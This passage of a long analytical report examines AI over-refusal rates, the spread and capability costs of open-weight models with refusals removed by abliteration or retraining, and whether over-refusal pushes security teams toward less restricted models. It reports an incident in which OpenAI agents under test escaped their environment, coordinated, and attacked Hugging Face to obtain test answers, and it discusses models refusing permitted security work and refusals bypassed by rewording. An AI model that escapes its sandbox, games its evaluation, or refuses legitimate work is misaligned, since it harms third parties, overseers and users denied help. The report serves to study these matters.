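Anthropic's 2026 results for permitted security work suggest that at least some newer models refuse much less than these 2024 ones before any classifier intervenes. The study may also have overcounted refusals, because a program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. The list included clear refusals such as "I'm unable to", but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful reply that taught a student how to find a potentially malicious file would count as a refusal. Phrases like these naturally come up more often in answers about malware and exploits, which could explain part of the difference between subjects.

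The researchers also meant "refusal" to cover degraded help, such as generic advice without usable details. The 12.2% figure is therefore not the share of requests that models refused outright, though students who got vague answers still had reason to be dissatisfied.

Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The program agreed with their majority verdict 80% of the time, but it called half the replies refusals and the people called only 35% refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. That doesn't necessarily follow. The figures imply that the program flagged 100 of the 200 replies and was right about 65 of them, and that it missed 5 refusals among the other 100. In the full set, it flagged 291 replies and passed 2,099. If it made errors at the same rates there, the true number of refusals would be

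(0.65 × 291) + (0.05 × 2,099) ≈ 294

which is almost the same as the published count. The 12.2% may be about right because the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. They need not cancel out within each subject.

Some of the groups were also small. The percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained attack vocabulary and about 130 included a claim of authorisation. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both, seems to be based on only about ten requests. The paper doesn't give the number of requests about system hardening.

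The zero refusal rate for log analysis is partly due to how the researchers sorted the requests. They put each request in the first category whose keywords it matched, and log analysis came last, so a request about traces of malware in a log counted as malware analysis. The result therefore can't be used to predict refusals in a case like Hugging Face's, where the log was full of attack commands.

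We also don't know whether the refusals harmed the students. The paper describes comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but doesn't report the result.

### How an average hides the people it affects

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, 1% of them from security staff. The model refuses 10% of the security staff's requests and 0.01% of everyone else's. The number of refusals is

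(10,000 × 10%) + (990,000 × 0.01%) = 1,000 + 99 = 1,099

or about 0.11% of all requests. The provider can truthfully report that it refuses about one request in 900, even though security staff are refused one time in ten. They send 1% of the requests and receive 91% of the refusals. A security analyst who sends 50 requests a day would run into five refusals daily, while a typical user with the same workload would wait 200 days for one.

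Real refusals are concentrated too, though the best evidence comes from small tests. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 harmless biology prompts to several models, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, counting indirect refusals. Twelve prompts can't represent a whole field, and the results depended on how the researchers framed the requests. One change raised Sonnet's rate to 61.7%. Still, a biologist with questions like these couldn't use an overall refusal rate of less than 1% to predict how often a model would refuse them.

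A low refusal rate matters more in long tasks. If an AI agent has to make 20 requests to finish a job and each has a 1% chance of being refused, refusals will interrupt about 18% of jobs. A person can reword a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues worry that an unattended security agent might fail without anyone noticing.

A provider could find these problems by publishing separate refusal rates for different kinds of work, measured with its classifiers on. It would still have to decide which requests are legitimate, and users with the most ambiguous requests often complain most about refusals.

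### The case for cautious refusal

If typing "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) reliably got a model to help, attackers would type it too. Verified-access programmes check credentials outside the conversation, but without such a check, providers have good reason to give these claims little weight.

The 2024 models refused *more* often when a user claimed to be authorised, which is harder to justify. It makes sense only if people with bad intentions make such claims more often than honest users do. The competition data can't show whether they do, because every claim in it was true. The data also contained no harmful requests, so a model that complied with every request would have got a perfect score.

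A refusal can be reasonable even when the user is honest. One student, practicing for a competition try-out, asked Llama for a program that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. An intruder could use the same program, and the request gave no proof of who owned the network. Llama refused, but when the researchers removed some of the competition context, it started to explain how to build the program. Such caution is worth the inconvenience only if rewording the request doesn't get around it, because otherwise an honest user who accepts the first refusal goes without help that an attacker may get by trying again.

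The strongest argument for caution is that a rare request can lead to very serious harm. Suppose a wrongful block costs a user $10 in lost time, and one request in 100,000 would lead to $10 million of damage. Blocking all 100,000 requests prevents an average of $100 of damage per request, so the blocks are worth their cost even though 99,999 of them are wrongful. If the damage would be only $100,000, the average falls to $1 and the provider should let the requests through.

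The calculation includes only damage that the block would prevent. After the Amazon report, Anthropic found that many less capable models, including two from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. An attacker could have used one of those instead, so blocking Fable 5 probably prevented little damage but gave developers more false alarms. In biology, by contrast, Anthropic's own assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere. If other providers' models catch up, the same block would prevent less.

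Anthropic also argues that without the crude biology filter, it would have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a better filter. Releasing the model with the crude filter was clearly better for programmers, but for biologists the model was close to useless for biology either way.

A provider that can't identify the person making a request can sometimes consider who usually makes that kind of request. Opus 5's safeguards allow anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, because a program's developers normally have the source code and outside attackers often don't. The safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, the form that users receive. Anthropic acknowledges that this also blocks some people who have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

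## How widespread are models with their refusals removed, and what do they lose?

Anthropic can keep blocking searches of compiled programs because it runs Opus 5 on its own systems. A company that releases an open-weight model gives up that control. Anyone who downloads the parameters can change them so the model rarely refuses, then publish the altered version.

### From retraining to automation

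People remove refusals either by training the model further or by altering the parameters linked to refusing, a method called abliteration. Hobbyists used further training to make the first well-known uncensored models, published in 2023. Abliteration grew out of 2024 research by Andrew Arditi and his colleagues. They found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

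Neither method was expensive even then. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) mentions a team that used 2024 technology to strip most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. But the work still took some understanding of how models are built. Then, in November 2025, people began using a tool that automated it, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the security company 10a Labs.

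### How many are there?

10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies among uploads to Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. A compressed copy stores the parameters less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. To find candidates, 10a Labs searched for telltale words in English, Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

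GPT-5 made a single pass, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement, so the error in these counts is unknown. The search would also have missed altered models whose descriptions didn't contain the words it looked for, and any uploaded only to other sites.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and counted 11,598 uncensored models. They started from about 1,200 models that they had labelled as uncensored, and traced which other models people had built from them or trained on the same data. All 84 models they checked at random fitted their definition, but that definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. Their most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral, which had not yet trained it to refuse anything.

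Sokhansanj also searched by keyword and found 8,608 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. One of the keywords was "roleplay", which would also pick up interactive fiction models with their refusals intact. Stokel-Walker reports a narrower count of models with one of a few explicit labels.

| Count | What it includes | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Any model without proper safeguards, altered or not | Models up to early 2025 | 11,598 |
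| Sokhansanj | Keyword matches, originals and copies together | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs, originals | Models whose refusals somebody deliberately reduced | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, copies | Compressed versions of those models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 8,164 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models with an explicit label | July 2026 | Over 6,500 |

The oldest count is the largest because it uses the broadest definition. The figure of 3,471 is the best starting point for estimating how many times people have removed a model's refusals, but it counts repositories, which may include the same model more than once.

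The 6,500 explicitly labelled uncensored models would be about 0.2% of all models on Hugging Face, which the non-profit AI Forensics puts at over 2.9 million in July 2026. But that total also includes image generators, speech recognisers and probably many uploads that nobody uses, so the percentage is a poor guide to the share of language-model users who have turned to an uncensored model.

### Did automation cause the growth?

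People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the automated tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of accounts that had produced at least one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Growth had apparently been slowing in the summer of 2025, which Sokhansanj attributed to a shortage of notable new models to alter.

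The tool explains much of the increase but perhaps not all of it. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, people made about 183 models a month with the tool and about 155 without it, which is still more than the earlier average of 89. This may be partly because 89 is an average over nearly two years, and the rate was probably higher by the end. Some of the 155 may also have been made with the tool, because 38% of all the originals had no information about which tool was used.

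On GitHub, a site where developers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on uncensored models. New ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, months before the automated tool, and coincided with improvements to a registry that lets people easily install and run a model on their own computer. The instructions of 43% of the applications mentioned that registry, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powered 30% of the applications, mainly because the registry offered it by default.

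Developers therefore seem to have responded more to how easy uncensored models were to run than to how many were available. The timing doesn't prove this, because developers were building more AI applications of every kind in 2025.

### Why downloads don't count users

Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads of the models in the sample. By comparison, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million by itself. These figures count downloads, not people. Somebody who runs a model on a rented machine may download it again each time they start a new machine. A developer whose automated tests downloaded a model 50 times a day would add 1,500 downloads in a month.

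The figures can also be too low. Hugging Face hid or did not track downloads for about a tenth of the repositories, and its figures leave out copies obtained elsewhere. A business can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. Lin and colleagues mention one subscription service that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. 10a Labs describes another company that paid for its own uncensored model, sells access to it, and also released it publicly. Other people then published 73 repackaged versions.

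Counting repositories and counting downloads can lead to opposite conclusions. In Sokhansanj's data, repositories labelled as compressed were 47.5% of the total but received only 10.1% of the downloads. The repository count makes compressed copies look like the main way people get uncensored models, and 10a Labs argues that a model is hardly available to application developers until somebody has compressed it. The download share may be an underestimate, because Sokhansanj treated any model without a compression label as uncompressed, and the registry that most of the applications mentioned has its own downloads. Still, many of the compressed copies on Hugging Face seem to have had few users.

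### Do the altered models stop refusing?

Sokhansanj tested whether the modified models matched their labels by giving 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of them and to five unmodified models. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to judge the replies, and in a sample of 300, its judgements about compliance matched Sokhansanj's own 99.7% of the time. 10a Labs quotes a lower figure for the modified models, 74.1%, from the preprint Sokhansanj posted a month before the journal article.

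The gap is too wide to be an accident of the sample, but it doesn't measure exactly how much the alterations changed, because the averages compare two groups of models rather than each modified model with its own original. One of the five unmodified models had weak safeguards and complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%. An uncensored version of that model was also tested and complied more often. The compliance figures also include partial answers, and some of the prompts concerned matters that only Chinese or European regulations restrict.

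These models complied with an average of 80% of unsafe requests and refused or failed to answer the rest. About 3% of their replies were errors or nonsense, and most of the other replies that didn't comply were refusals of some kind. Compliance increased least for requests for biased or stereotyped material.

### What do the models lose?

A model's refusals depend on the same parameters as its other abilities, so removing the refusals could damage those abilities. Researchers can measure any damage by giving the model the same test before and after the change.

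Removing a model's refusals usually does little damage to its scores on tests of general knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, before and after removing their refusals. Five of the altered models scored within a percentage point of their originals, and the sixth fell from 74.7% to 72.6%.

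In a broader comparison, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) ran 42 altered versions of ten models through five tests of knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and writing code. The average change across the tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. Young treats differences of one or two points on a single test as noise. Public versions of two newer models also showed only small changes.

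Some losses were much larger than the averages. One of the 42 models dropped 13.2 points on a coding test. Young also altered some models further to check the main results, and one of these lost 21.4 points on average and 53 on one of the coding tests. An uploader might not notice such damage, because the quick check Young used to limit how far each model drifted from its original did not predict the loss of ability, and the models with the two largest losses both passed it.

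Harder reasoning seems to suffer more. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) altered four models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, and tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult logic puzzles. In all but two of the results, the altered models did worse, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score, so a model that had solved 60% of the problems would then solve between 42% and 57%.

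*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) singles out multi-step arithmetic as especially sensitive to damage because one mistake can spoil everything after it. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 99% of the time, it reaches the correct answer in about 82% of attempts (0.99²⁰). If the alteration lowers its accuracy on each step to 98%, the success rate falls to about 67%. A multiple-choice test that asks for one letter could easily miss a change of that size.

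Users of popular versions can't assume that the uploader found these faults. In an independent comparison, one altered model with about 216,000 downloads scored only 0.7 points below its original on general knowledge, but 5.8 points below it on a test of questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The alteration may have made the model more likely to agree with what people commonly say, which would matter to anyone who chose an uncensored model hoping for franker answers.

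Sokhansanj is more optimistic and concludes that removing safeguards need not make a model less able. The conclusion rests mainly on the low rate of errors and nonsense, which was about 3% for the modified models and zero for the unmodified ones. This shows that the modified models could still write coherent replies, but not that the replies were correct. Even a 3% rate would be a nuisance in a long automated job. Removing the safeguards may not have caused all of these failures, because several of the modified models were compressed copies, and compression can also reduce accuracy.

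Removing refusals adds little skill. Young cites an earlier experiment in which an alteration raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 on a scale of 0 to 1, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

The benefit to users is fewer wrongful refusals. On 350 harmless prompts, over-refusal fell significantly in 41 of Young's 42 models. Whether this makes up for the loss depends on how often the original refused. Suppose the original model succeeds at 80% of the tasks it attempts, and the altered version succeeds at 77% but never refuses. If the original refuses 10% of a security analyst's requests, it completes only 72% of the analyst's tasks (0.90 × 0.80), so the altered version does better. For someone whose requests are almost never refused, the original completes nearly 80% and the altered version does worse.

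### One alteration, many users

Each administrator who wanted SELinux off had to switch it off on their own machines. With open-weight models, one person can remove the refusals and share the result with everyone else. 10a Labs found that other people had made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of 192 original uncensored models from a single account. The average across all such originals was 2.4 copies, or about 1.9 without that account. Somebody who installs one of these copies doesn't need to know how refusals work, and may never have used the version that refused.

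This also makes the numbers hard to compare. Each machine in the Fedora survey had a setting that its user had chosen or at least left unchanged. The 3,471 originals reflect the choices of about a thousand uploaders, 61% of whom published only one model, and nobody knows how many people use the resulting models.

The original developer can't reverse the change either. Red Hat could repair its diagnostic tool on customers' machines, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has no way to reach the altered copies. It can release a better model with its refusals intact, but people who want the new abilities without the refusals may not have to wait long for an altered version, since Sokhansanj found that jumps in the number of uncensored models tended to follow major releases. Some researchers have proposed training that makes refusals harder to remove, but Young found no consistent sign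 that removal was harder in newer models than in their predecessors.

Taking down one copy of a model can leave others online. After 10a Labs had collected its data, an account disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed copies of models. 10a Labs says that downstream copies of those models survive, but not how many of the 936 have one. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had spread from Hugging Face to five other leading platforms. They did not find the rest there, so a takedown may still work fairly well against an obscure model that nobody copied, though it would work less well against a popular one.

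Users sometimes copy models because they expect a takedown. When the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, under pressure from payment processors, its users organised to download the models and reupload them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. These were image generators, but language models are just as easy to copy.

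Copying is more concentrated than production, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' data. Acting against a few copiers would therefore affect a larger share of the supply than acting against the same number of producers. But other people could take over the copying, and much of it is already automated.

### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face does not ban models just for having their refusals removed. Its content policy, updated in May (Hugging Face, 2026), prohibits content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". According to Stokel-Walker, it also prohibits models designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access. An uncensored model might write malware for anyone who asked, but it might also write a novel, and its maker may not have designed it for either. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns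 a model into an answering machine", while Arditi said he felt torn.

Gorwa and Veale (2023) foresaw this difficulty in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. Moderators on a video site can watch a video and decide whether it breaks the rules. A model can contain objectionable material, but it is also an open-ended tool, and its output depends on who uses it and how.

Hugging Face's policy covers two kinds of harm even when the maker didn't intend them. Before uploading anything, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Read literally, this would require precautions from anyone who uploads a general-purpose model without its refusals, since refusals help reduce that risk.

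Hugging Face had enforced its rules unevenly by November 2026. In early October it took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations, an altered version of the capable Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered other altered models a month later, and that other accounts openly marketed theirs for attacks. The makers of one such model said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Lin and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Hugging Face did not screen for uncensored models and acted only when users complained, which would explain some of the unevenness.

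The models on offer have also become more dangerous than the hobbyist versions of 2023. In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, Anthropic found that the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that making such models freely available to everyone was different. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model branded for cyberattacks and left others up.

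## Does over-refusal drive practitioners to less restricted models?

In July 2026, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's security team, so the team turned to an ordinary open-weight model, even though Hugging Face's site offers thousands of uncensored ones. Companies and commentators have since cited the incident as proof that over-refusal drives customers away. The incident shows that refusals can make skilled people change models, but it is much less clear how often that happens or whether it explains the demand for models that seldom refuse.

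### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face's servers automatically process uploaded datasets. An intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in that process and run code on the servers. The intruder then collected credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems, and spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, but the company did not yet know which model had powered the agents.

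The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it had been testing its models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced and its usual classifiers off. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the test's answers. Roughly 700 agents coordinated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

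Hugging Face's staff wanted language models to reconstruct the order of events from the log of more than 17,000 entries, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that the models did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face did not at first name the hosted models whose guardrails had blocked this work. Its longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to the account, as quoted in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the models had "refused a large part of that work", so they may have done some of it. The staff then ran the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

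Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, and the company's disclosure does not mention removing any of the model's refusals. The team used a compressed version, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, but compression isn't a way of removing refusals.

GLM-5.2 may have done the work because its developer trained it to refuse less. The staff also used it without a provider's guardrail classifier, which may have helped. The remedy depends on which cause mattered, because a provider can switch off a classifier for a customer it trusts but can't so easily retrain a model for one customer.

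Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company. Privacy can't have been the main reason for the move, though, because the staff had been willing to send the log to outside providers. Hugging Face wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and said it was passing its experience on to the providers.

It did advise other defenders to choose and check a capable self-hosted model before they need one. A team that follows this advice may keep using the local model even if hosted ones stop refusing. Some administrators left SELinux off for years after the original problem had gone, and a team that has paid for the machines and learned to run the model has even less reason to go back to a hosted one.

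### Other reports of switching

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, soon described a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). His team asked two hosted coding agents to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source agent for office tasks that he had just released with a colleague. OpenAI's agent mapped possible lines of attack and then refused to go further, while Anthropic's tried to pass the job to a less capable model. The team finished the review with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, running inside OpenWorker.

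Ng writes that the review gave the team confidence in its system, but he doesn't say what the review found, so we can't tell whether the open-weight models did a better job than Anthropic's less capable model would have. He also writes that he can think of no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could have submitted the same files with the same request.

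Ng had reasons to welcome the result. His account also advertises OpenWorker, and he was already campaigning against restrictions on open-weight models. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), an earlier letter about the Hugging Face incident, he accepted that models should refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts, but argued that openness makes technology safer. He would therefore have needed less provocation than most people to switch, though this doesn't make his account of the refusals doubtful.

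Many complaints about over-refusal don't mention switching models. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer recounts asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objects to the paperwork for an exemption and to being sent to an older model that still resists. He also points out that criminals can use abliterated models without asking anyone. His argument is about who the safeguards hurt, and it doesn't show how many engineers in his position switch to other models.

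Some security specialists still wanted a model whose safeguards annoyed them. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to block the distribution of Claude Fable 5, after reports that users could get around its safeguards. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that security leaders wrote a letter defending the model, though they noted that its strict guardrails had been a "source of humor" among their colleagues on launch day. Alex Stamos, one of its defenders, argued that shutting down the best American capabilities was dangerous. People can evidently find a safeguard very annoying and still want the product, at least when the product is unusually capable.

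### The argument for a second model

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, makes a general argument from complaints like these in *The safety penalty* (August 2026). The title refers to the burden that public-facing guardrails place on legitimate security work. Each refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, and during an attack the lost time helps the attacker. Talos argues that this burden was worth accepting while hosted models were far ahead, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning.

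This explains why more practitioners might switch to open-weight models even if hosted models refused no more often than before. Suppose a hosted model does a job in one hour and an open-weight model takes five. If the hosted model refuses half the time, and each refusal adds two hours of rewording, it averages two hours and is still faster. Once the open-weight model can do the job in 90 minutes, the same refusals make switching worthwhile. How much friction people tolerate depends on their alternatives as well as on the safeguard.

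Talos proposes several ways to avoid refusals. An organisation can run its own model, rent machines from a company that adds no refusals, or share a model with others in its industry. It can also keep its hosted model for most work and install a gateway, a program that detects refusals and sends the refused requests to a less restricted model. Talos acknowledges that each option has drawbacks, including scarce equipment, the need for specialist staff, and disputes over who sets the rules for a shared model.

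In its account of the Hugging Face incident, Talos calls GLM-5.2 "unconstrained" and writes that switching to it delayed the response. Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure mentions neither an unconstrained model nor a delay. Trying the hosted models first must have taken some time, but nobody has published how much, and the comparison Hugging Face gave was favourable, hours instead of days. Talos also writes that every refusal during an incident multiplies a team's effort by zero, which can't be right if the analyst can still do the work by hand.

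Cisco sells security products to the organisations it is advising. SANS, which sells courses to security staff, also has an interest, and it gives much the same advice. It tells organisations to get a vetted model running on their own machines, and to build their tools so that they can replace the model if a supplier changes its policies. The advice could still be sound, because having a backup can make sense even without proof that the current supplier is unreliable.

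Hugging Face has the most obvious interest. Its business depends on open models, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, had opposed restrictions on them before the incident, as Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Delangue also went further than his company's disclosure and argued against safeguards on at least some models. He wrote on X that defenders everywhere need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

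Within days of the incident, companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had signed an open letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Stories of defenders whose requests were refused helped opponents of a ban, so we should expect to hear more of them than of teams that reworded a request and carried on.

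### What the providers replied

When a reporter asked whether the safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI pointed to its July 21 statement and Anthropic did not immediately respond, AsiaOne reported. Hugging Face had not yet said publicly that the refusing models were Anthropic's.

OpenAI had written that it was admitting Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives approved defenders more help with security work, and it encouraged others to apply. In effect, OpenAI treated the block as a failure to identify the customer. The safeguard remains in place for everyone else, including companies that had not applied before they were attacked.

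Providers have some reason to be wary of looser rules. AsiaOne reports that attackers in recent breaches got models to help by posing as defenders. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, said the guardrails were giving competitors an opening, but that American companies should change who gets access to which abilities rather than abandon the safeguards. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, stressed that restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models.

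Such restrictions can still hold attackers back if they have to use a weaker model or set up the machines to run one.

### Four reasons to use a less restricted model

People may leave a hosted model because it refused them by mistake or for other reasons, and the effect of a more accurate safeguard depends on why they leave.

| Reason for leaving | Example | If mistaken refusals became rare |
|---|---|---|
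| Mistaken refusals | A security team can't get its own attack log analysed | The reason would fade |
| Content the developer meant to refuse | A criminal wants working ransomware | It would remain |
| Objection to the developer's authority | A user thinks no company should decide what a program on their computer may answer | It would remain |
| Privacy, cost or local control | A company won't send its customers' records to an outside provider | It would remain |

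People can have lawful reasons for wanting content that a developer deliberately refuses. Some developers, for example, rule out explicit fiction even for adults. A more accurate safeguard would not help an adult who wants it, but a different policy would.

People can have several of these reasons at once. If the hosted models had answered every request they were supposed to answer, Hugging Face would probably have finished its analysis with the models it tried first. Cisco Talos would still want a fallback, because it also objects to outside companies changing the rules or the model without warning, and it wants organisations to control their own safeguards.

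Cost probably explains much of the general move to Chinese open-weight models. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many models. Since early February, American companies have sent more than 30% of their weekly OpenRouter traffic to Chinese models, up from 11% the year before. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese media, cites these figures from the broadcaster CNBC, which named sharply lower prices as the main cause. Anthropic didn't release Fable 5 until June, so that model's unusually strict safeguards can't have started the shift.

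A rise in the use of Chinese models on OpenRouter is poor evidence of demand for uncensored ones. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models. Its figures measure the amount of text processed, so a few heavy users can shift them. Most of the traffic also presumably goes to ordinary models, with whatever refusals their developers gave them.

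### What makers and sellers of uncensored models offer

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, published some of the early uncensored models in 2023. In *Uncensored Models*, he accepts that a public chatbot should resist dangerous questions and calls OpenAI's choices pretty good for general purposes, but he gives four reasons why uncensored models should exist as well.

Hartford's complaint about blocked uses comes closest to over-refusal. If a model refuses to write a murderer's scene for a novelist, the refusal is probably a mistake. But his complaint also covers erotic role-play and curiosity about how to build a bomb. Many developers would deliberately make a model refuse the bomb question, even when the user is only curious, because the answer would be equally useful to someone who meant to build one.

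His other reasons have little to do with mistakes. He argues that American popular culture is not the only culture, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserve models that reflect their values. He says that a model on his own computer should do what he wants, as his car and his toaster do. He also argues that people who want to build their own safeguards need to start from a model without someone else's. Such a developer might end up with a stricter model than the original.

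So mistaken refusals are only part of one of Hartford's four reasons. His list doesn't show how much of the demand they account for, because he didn't rank his reasons and was explaining why he made the models, not why other people use them. He was also defending his own work, and 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reports that the venture-capital firm later gave him a grant for it. His reasons do show that making ChatGPT's refusals more accurate would not have satisfied him.

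By September 2026, a company was selling an altered version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3. It advertised that the model would do the offensive security work, authorised attack exercises and tests of AI agents that other models refuse. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* suggests the company was targeting developers annoyed by oversensitive safeguards, especially Anthropic's. Many customers had complained that Fable 5 refused harmless requests about security and biology.

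The company runs the model itself and does not offer the altered parameters for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Customers still have to send their data to an outside provider, so privacy and local control can't be much of an attraction. They are also still subject to that provider's rules. The company told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, so the service wouldn't suit someone who objects to any company setting limits.

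That makes the service better evidence of demand for fewer refusals than most uncensored models are. But it doesn't show which refusals customers want to avoid, because the advertisement could appeal both to an authorised tester whom Fable 5 has blocked by mistake and to a criminal whom it has blocked correctly. The advertisement is also only evidence of what the company expects to sell, not of how many people have bought it.

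Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, objected that companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Gizmodo called it reckless to respond to excessive refusals by removing all safeguards. A service that kept its safeguards but wrongly refused fewer requests would serve the blocked tester just as well, but it would be much harder to build, because its developer would have to solve a problem that the larger companies haven't solved.

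### What people build with uncensored models

Public applications show what some developers do with uncensored models. 10a Labs sorted 1,643 of them by function. General-purpose chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and programs that process documents another 16%. The rest included coding tools, sexual role-play and storytelling. The two sexual categories accounted for 92 applications, or about 6%, fewer than the models' reputation might suggest.

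10a Labs also judged 411 of the applications (25%) to be explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. At least 145 of these were neither cybersecurity tools nor dedicated malware generators, since there were only 257 of the former and nine of the latter.

10a Labs labelled the other 75%, 1,232 applications, "ambiguous" because they could serve harmless or harmful purposes. It had no separate label for harmless applications, so the results don't show how many developers were escaping mistaken refusals. Taken at face value, they are consistent with any share from none to 75%.

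Even the 75% ceiling is uncertain, because these classifications, like 10a Labs' counts of models, came from an AI model whose output nobody checked. A tool "designed for hacking" might belong to a criminal or to a security tester hired to attack a client's systems. If the classifier labelled some authorised tools malicious, the true ceiling would be higher.

The document programs are the hardest group to explain, because summarising or sorting files seldom calls for forbidden content. A developer processing thousands of court records might want a less restricted model because others mistakenly refuse text that describes a murder. Another might want to keep confidential files on the company's own machines. A third might have installed the first model they found.

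10a Labs describes the removal of safeguards in the ambiguous applications as a deliberate design choice. That fits poorly with its finding that the most common family of uncensored models was common mainly because it was available by default in a popular registry. The count also includes applications that only recommend an uncensored model. Some of these developers may have wanted a free model that ran on a laptop, and would have been equally happy with one that occasionally refused.

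Usage also varies greatly among the applications. Together they had just over 11,600 stars (bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like), an average of about seven each. A count of projects gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a chatbot with thousands of users. It also leaves out private company tools, and a security team that needed an uncensored model for its own investigations would have little reason to publish the tool it built.

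### How to test whether refusals cause the switch

A provider could test whether over-refusal drives customers away by changing how often its safeguards make mistakes and tracking what customers do. Anthropic could do this with the August 2026 revision of its biology filter. If over-refusal does drive people away, biologists should have moved some of their work back to Anthropic's models after the revision.

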